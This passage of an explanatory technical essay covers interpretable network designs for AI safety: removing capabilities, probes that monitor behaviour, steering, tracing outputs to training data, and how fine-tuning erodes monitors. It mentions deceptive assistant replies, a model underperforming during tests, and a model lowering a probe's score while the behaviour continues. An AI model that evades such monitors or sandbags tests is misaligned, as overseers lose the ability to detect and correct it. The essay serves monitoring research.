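so that a reply never makes the customer more confident of a falsehood. The reply about the inspection now fails, as it should. But so does a truthful answer to a question about the tyres, if learning that they are new makes the customer slightly more confident in the brakes. To allow that answer, the definition would have to mention the model's intentions, which are no easier to formalise. It also requires a mathematical model of what customers believe.

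Another difficulty is that the template bounds an average over a known distribution of inputs, but nobody knows the distribution of future conversations. Even a very high average would allow some deceptive conversations.

Developers can prove a narrower property. For example, a monotone network could calculate a warning score from the severity of each fault in the car's service record. If a mild brake fault triggered the warning, every more severe one would too. The proof would not cover faults the garage never recorded, and the assistant could still put the warning at the end of a long, favorable description of the car.

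## Choose a design for a particular safety goal

Safety goals differ in how specialised a component must be. Deleting a skill requires knowing that no other part of the network can perform it, whereas explaining a single answer does not. Two percentages describe this specialisation, as with the experts in a mixture-of-experts model. Exclusivity is how much of the component's activity belongs to a given job, and completeness is how much of that job the component covers.

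### Two components for one skill

In this invented example, a model receives 1,000,000 requests, 1,000 of which involve a hazardous skill. Two of its components seem to have specialised in that skill.

| | Component A | Component B |
|---|---|---|
| Active on hazardous requests | 950 | 700 |
| Active on other requests | 9,990 | 100 |
| Total alarms | 10,940 | 800 |
| Alarms that are right | 8.7% | 87.5% |
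| Hazardous requests missed | 50 | 300 |

A is active on only 1 per cent of harmless requests, but harmless requests are so common that they cause most of its alarms. If a tenth of all requests were hazardous and A's activation rates stayed the same, 91 per cent of its alarms would be correct. The exclusivity figure therefore depends on the mix of requests as well as on the network.

B is better for explaining an output. If B was active while the model wrote an answer, the request involved the hazardous skill seven times in eight. The same inference from A would be wrong more than nine times in ten. Using either component as an explanation would also require evidence that it contributed to the answer.

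A is the better first filter because a second check can discard false alarms but can't recover hazardous requests that the filter missed. Suppose a slower check recognises 90 per cent of the hazardous requests it receives. If it follows A, it examines about 1.1 per cent of all requests and catches 855 of the 1,000 hazardous ones. If it follows B, it examines far fewer requests but catches only 630 hazardous ones. Raising an alarm when either component is active would add at most 150 alarms to A's total and miss between 0 and 50 hazardous requests.

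False alarms are a bigger problem when nobody checks them. Shilov and colleagues cite a classifier that finds 98 per cent of hazardous biology text, but only 44 per cent of what it flags is hazardous. Developers who filtered their training data with it would throw away over 8 per cent of the data, more than half of it harmless.

Deleting either component could fail, because these counts measure when a component is active, not whether the model needs it. If a third component can do the same work, deleting A may change nothing, even on the 950 requests where A was active. The missed requests suggest that the model may have such an alternative. If it used the skill successfully on the 300 requests where B was inactive, it could do so again after B is deleted. Deleting A could also disturb the answers to 9,990 harmless requests.

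### What removal, watching, steering and explanation need

Removing a capability requires specialisation that is both complete, so that none of the skill remains, and exclusive, so that other skills aren't damaged. Completeness matters more for safety, because developers can often repair side effects with further training, as Cloud and colleagues did after their virology test. The specialisation also has to cover what the network could do, including any backup that normally stays inactive. Developers can't assume that an ordinary mixture of experts has either property, since Lasy and colleagues found that routers select experts for many unrelated topics. Selective gradient masking comes closer, but developers still have to measure whether the skill has gone.

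A component can be used to monitor a behaviour as long as it is active whenever the behaviour occurs. This is a weaker form of completeness, because other components may also contribute to the behaviour. If Ana signs off every payroll but a colleague prepares half of it, watching Ana still shows when the payroll runs. Exclusivity reduces false alarms. Named concept variables can serve as monitors, and so can probes on an ordinary network, but in both cases reliability has to be measured. If the inputs have a natural order, a monotone network can guarantee by construction that a more severe input never lowers the alarm score.

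Steering that strengthens a behaviour requires exclusivity, so that it doesn't also strengthen unrelated content. It doesn't require completeness, because one sufficiently strong path can change the output. Hase and colleagues, for example, successfully edited facts in layers where tracing had found little sign of them. Steering that suppresses a behaviour requires both exclusivity and completeness, for the same reasons as removal. Steerling-8B guarantees a concept's direct effect on the logits, but the concept's effect on the finished text has to be measured.

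Exclusivity makes the component's name informative in an explanation of one output. B's inactivity on 300 other requests doesn't matter if B was active on the request being explained. The named components must still account for most of that output, or the explanation may leave out the real reason. Additive models meet this requirement by construction if their inputs are meaningful. Sparse circuits can also explain how the network combined its inputs, but only measurements support that explanation.

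### Tracing an output to training data

A developer who finds a false claim in a model's answer may want to know which training passages made it likely. The exact test is to retrain the model without those passages and see what it writes. Doing this for every passage would take far too long, so researchers estimate the effect with influence functions, which use the shape of the loss around the trained weights. Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prototype Language Models* that these estimates can disagree with actual retraining and can depend on details such as the order of the data.

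Their design, PRISM, makes part of the tracing a by-product of the prediction. It is an ordinary transformer until the last step. There, the program compares the final vector $\mathbf{z}$ with a bank of learned vectors called prototypes, keeps the few most similar ones, and splits the vector and the logit of each token $y$ into

$$\mathbf{z} = \sum_i a_i\,\mathbf{p}_i + \mathbf{r}, \qquad \ell_y = \sum_i a_i\,(\mathbf{p}_i\cdot W_y) + \mathbf{r}\cdot W_y,$$

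where $a_i$ is the similarity to prototype $\mathbf{p}_i$, which is never negative, and $\mathbf{r}$ is the remainder. Training penalties pull each prototype towards the nearest token vector in the batch and each token vector towards its nearest prototype. A prototype should therefore end up near the centre of a cluster of similar contexts, which a reader can look up. After "it can be fixed with a little", a model trained on children's stories gives high probabilities to "help", "glue" and "patience". A reader can list the prototypes that raised each word's logit, together with the training passages near them.

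PRISM models with 130 million to 1.6 billion parameters either beat comparable ordinary models on benchmarks or came within 2.5 percentage points of them on average. Estimating the influence of training data was about 500 times faster with PRISM than with post-hoc methods that used the same amount of memory. The split of the logit is exact, but it starts from a vector that the ordinary layers computed, and any passage in the training data may have shaped those layers. The passages near a prototype show which contexts the model represents similarly, but they don't show that those passages caused the answer.

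Madsen and colleagues also retrieve similar passages for Steerling-8B. A different model produced the vectors in their index, so they trained a small network to translate Steerling's vectors into the same space. They call the result a proxy for influence "rather than a faithful or causal account".

Retrieving similar passages requires neither kind of specialisation, but claiming that particular training data caused an answer requires both, applied to data instead of topics. The data must have trained only one component, and that component must have learned from nothing else. FlexOlmo comes close to supporting such a claim for an owner's whole collection, because anyone can run the model with and without the owner's expert and compare the answers. This comparison can't isolate the effect of a single document.

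### Problems nobody has named

Exclusive and complete specialisation both describe how a component relates to a stated job, so a designer can't require either for a job nobody has thought of. The choice of design then depends on how much of the network people can inspect and whether they would recognise a problem if they saw it.

If a model's list of concepts is fixed before training, an auditor can search it for "explosives" before the model exists, and a second training run would use the same names. Steerling-8B's list has over 33,000 entries, which its developers built from automatic tags on millions of documents. But the entries mostly describe what a passage is about. The list might lack a habit such as giving worse answers during a test, because no document may have had that as its topic, and it would include a danger nobody foresaw only by luck.

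Developers face the same choice with experts in a mixture. *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026) compares training objectives and finds that tasks and experts match clearly only when the objective explicitly rewards that match. Load balancing alone left the routing diffuse, although accuracy was about the same. Developers can therefore impose roles on experts with little effect on accuracy in that setting, but they have to name the tasks first.

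Steerling also learns a larger set of unnamed concepts, which training pushes to represent what the named ones leave out. In the final model, each logit draws on at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts, plus the remainder. Madsen and colleagues report that the named and unnamed concepts together account for 89 per cent of the predictions, measured by the absolute size of each part. If the named concepts contributed 2.0 to a logit, the unnamed ones 6.9 and the remainder 1.1, the measure would be 89 per cent, but the named concepts would account for only 20 per cent.

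When a network learns its own structure in training, it isn't limited to a fixed list of concepts, but people may have no word for what a unit represents. Someone also has to examine each unit, and the circuits in OpenAI's sparse networks took about a day each. The best evidence that this work can reveal an unforeseen problem comes from the bracket circuit, which researchers used to predict that an unmatched bracket in a comment would cause an error, though the network was small and the task was simple.

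Developers could combine the approaches by monitoring named concepts for known dangers and having a person review outputs with unusually large unnamed parts. Ley and colleagues note that when PRISM's remainder dominates, the model relies on information that the prototypes don't capture. The combination would still miss problems inside a concept with a harmless-sounding name, such as the gender preference in the first hiring network's "sports" variable, where the remainder was zero.

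### The designs compared

| Goal | Specialisation needed | Design | Assurance | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a capability | Both | Selective gradient masking | By construction for which weights labelled text updates directly; measured for the removal | About 6% of training compute, and labels for the data |
| Watch for a behaviour | Complete, in the sense of being active every time | Named concepts, or probes on an ordinary network | Measured | Little computing power, but new tests after each update |
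| | | Monotone network | By construction for the direction of the score | Inputs need a natural order |
| Steer a behaviour | Exclusive to strengthen it; both to suppress it | Steerling-8B | By construction for direct effects on logits; measured for text | 4% of parameters |
| Explain one output | Exclusive, with a small remainder | Additive model | By construction for the sum | Meaningful inputs, and sometimes lower accuracy |
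| | | Sparse circuit | Measured | 100 to 1,000 times the compute |
| Trace an output to training data | Neither for similar passages; both for causes | PRISM | By construction for the split; measured for the clusters | Up to 2.5 percentage points on benchmarks, on average |
| | | FlexOlmo | By construction for an owner's whole collection | A separate expert for each owner |
| Find unnamed problems | Neither; people must be able to inspect the whole network | Transformer Programs | By construction, the code is the whole network | Over 50 points of accuracy on the hardest task |
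| | | ParityTransformer | By construction for what enters the MLPs; measured for meanings | 8 to 14 times the training compute |

It is hard to tell how much Steerling's design lowers its performance. Before instruction training, its average benchmark score was about 10 per cent below that of similar-sized models, but those models were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

Experiments support using gradient masking for removal, although only in small models and mostly on text prediction. They also support using Steerling's concepts to strengthen a behaviour and probes to detect one. The preference for completeness in a first filter follows from arithmetic. The claims that suppression needs both kinds of specialisation and that explanation needs exclusivity rest on reasoning. For tracing, researchers have measured PRISM's speed and accuracy, but the limit on what its clusters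 show about causes comes from reasoning about the design. The choice of design for unnamed problems has the weakest support, with only reasoning and a few examples from very small networks behind it.

### How further training changes a component's role

Developers often continue training a model after they have tested its components, such as by fine-tuning it on example answers or using reinforcement learning to reward some of its answers over others. Guarantees by construction still hold as long as the equations stay the same, so Steerling's logits would still be exact sums. But the role measured for a component may change, because earlier layers can start sending it different information, its own weights can change, and later layers can use its output differently.

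Suppose hazardous requests shift a model's activations by 2 units along the direction that a probe reads. If fine-tuning rotates this shift so that its cosine with the old direction is 0.5, the probe measures only 1 unit. The shift is still 2 units long, but the probe now misses some of the requests it used to detect.

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) measured this effect by training probes on two small language models and testing the same probes after twelve kinds of update. The probes detected harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and the difference between unsafe requests and safe ones that resemble them. The score was the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory, lowered the score by 0.05 or more in only 2 per cent of tests.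 Fine-tuning did so in 43 to 54 per cent, depending on the method, and in 13.75 per cent the score ended below 0.70, which Duan considered unusable.

Probes for personal information were the most fragile, and those for unsafe requests were the most stable. But *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) tested a different model on the same set of safe and unsafe requests, and its standard probes lost roughly 8 to 10 points out of 100 after the model was fine-tuned on refusals. A probe that still works after an update to one model may therefore fail after an update to another.

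Comparing whole activation vectors can hide these changes. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned a model with one billion parameters on several tasks. In a late layer, the activations kept a cosine of at least 0.96 with the originals, but the similarity of the features that a sparse autoencoder found in them fell as low as 0.56. A cosine of 0.96 still allows a change perpendicular to the original vector equal to 28 per cent of the new vector's length, which could switch many features on or off. The autoencoder had learned only from the original model, so some of the difference may reflect its poor fit to the fine-tuned one.

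Reinforcement learning also moves directions. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026), a study of reasoning and memorisation, compared a separating direction before and after such training and found an average cosine of about 0.45 across layers. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), the overlap between the active features and the original set fell steadily from 1 to 0.72, and the largest changes were near the output. That study's autoencoder left about half of the variation in the activations unexplained, so it may have missed other changes.

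The risk is greater if developers use a monitor's score as a training signal, because the model can then improve its score by changing how it represents the behaviour. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) warns that a fixed probe's score can fall while the behaviour continues. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), training that sent gradients through the probe moved the readable direction further from the original than the other training methods did, with an average cosine of 0.53 compared with 0.65 to 0.75. Madsen and colleagues suggest that future training could reward a model for using particular concepts, which would create a similar risk for Steerling's named variables.

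In a mixture of experts, an expert's role can change even if its weights hardly do, because the router may send it different tokens. *Audio-DeepThinker* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to an audio model with 128 experts per layer. In a deep layer, the router changed about three times as much as the experts, although both changes were very small. *AME-TS* (2026), a study of forecasting models, reports a larger shift. The consistency of an ordinary mixture's routing fell from about 0.73 to 0.40 during fine-tuning, while a version that trained its router to recognise types of data stayed much more stable.

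The available measurements of Steerling cover instruction training but not reinforcement learning. After instruction training, the share of predictions that passed through concepts rose slightly, from 87.6 to 89.3 per cent, and a language model judged the concept labels to fit about as well as before. But a measure of the overlap between named and unnamed concepts rose by 85 per cent, from 1.546 to 2.863, so an auditor has less reason to assume that information about a named danger stays in the named concepts.

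Developers can limit the drift or correct for it. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) penalizes changes to an image model that fall outside a fixed set of features. Duan instead ran unlabelled prompts through the old and new versions of each language model and fitted a map from the new activations back to the old ones. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it, by the lenient standard of recovering at least half of the lost score. The probes for personal information and harmful requests recovered almost completely.

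Developers still need to check such a repair with labelled examples. In the invented case, a developer who used component A as a filter would have to recount its misses after each round of fine-tuning. If A still missed 5 per cent of hazardous requests, a test set with only 20 of them would have more than a one-in-three chance of showing no misses.
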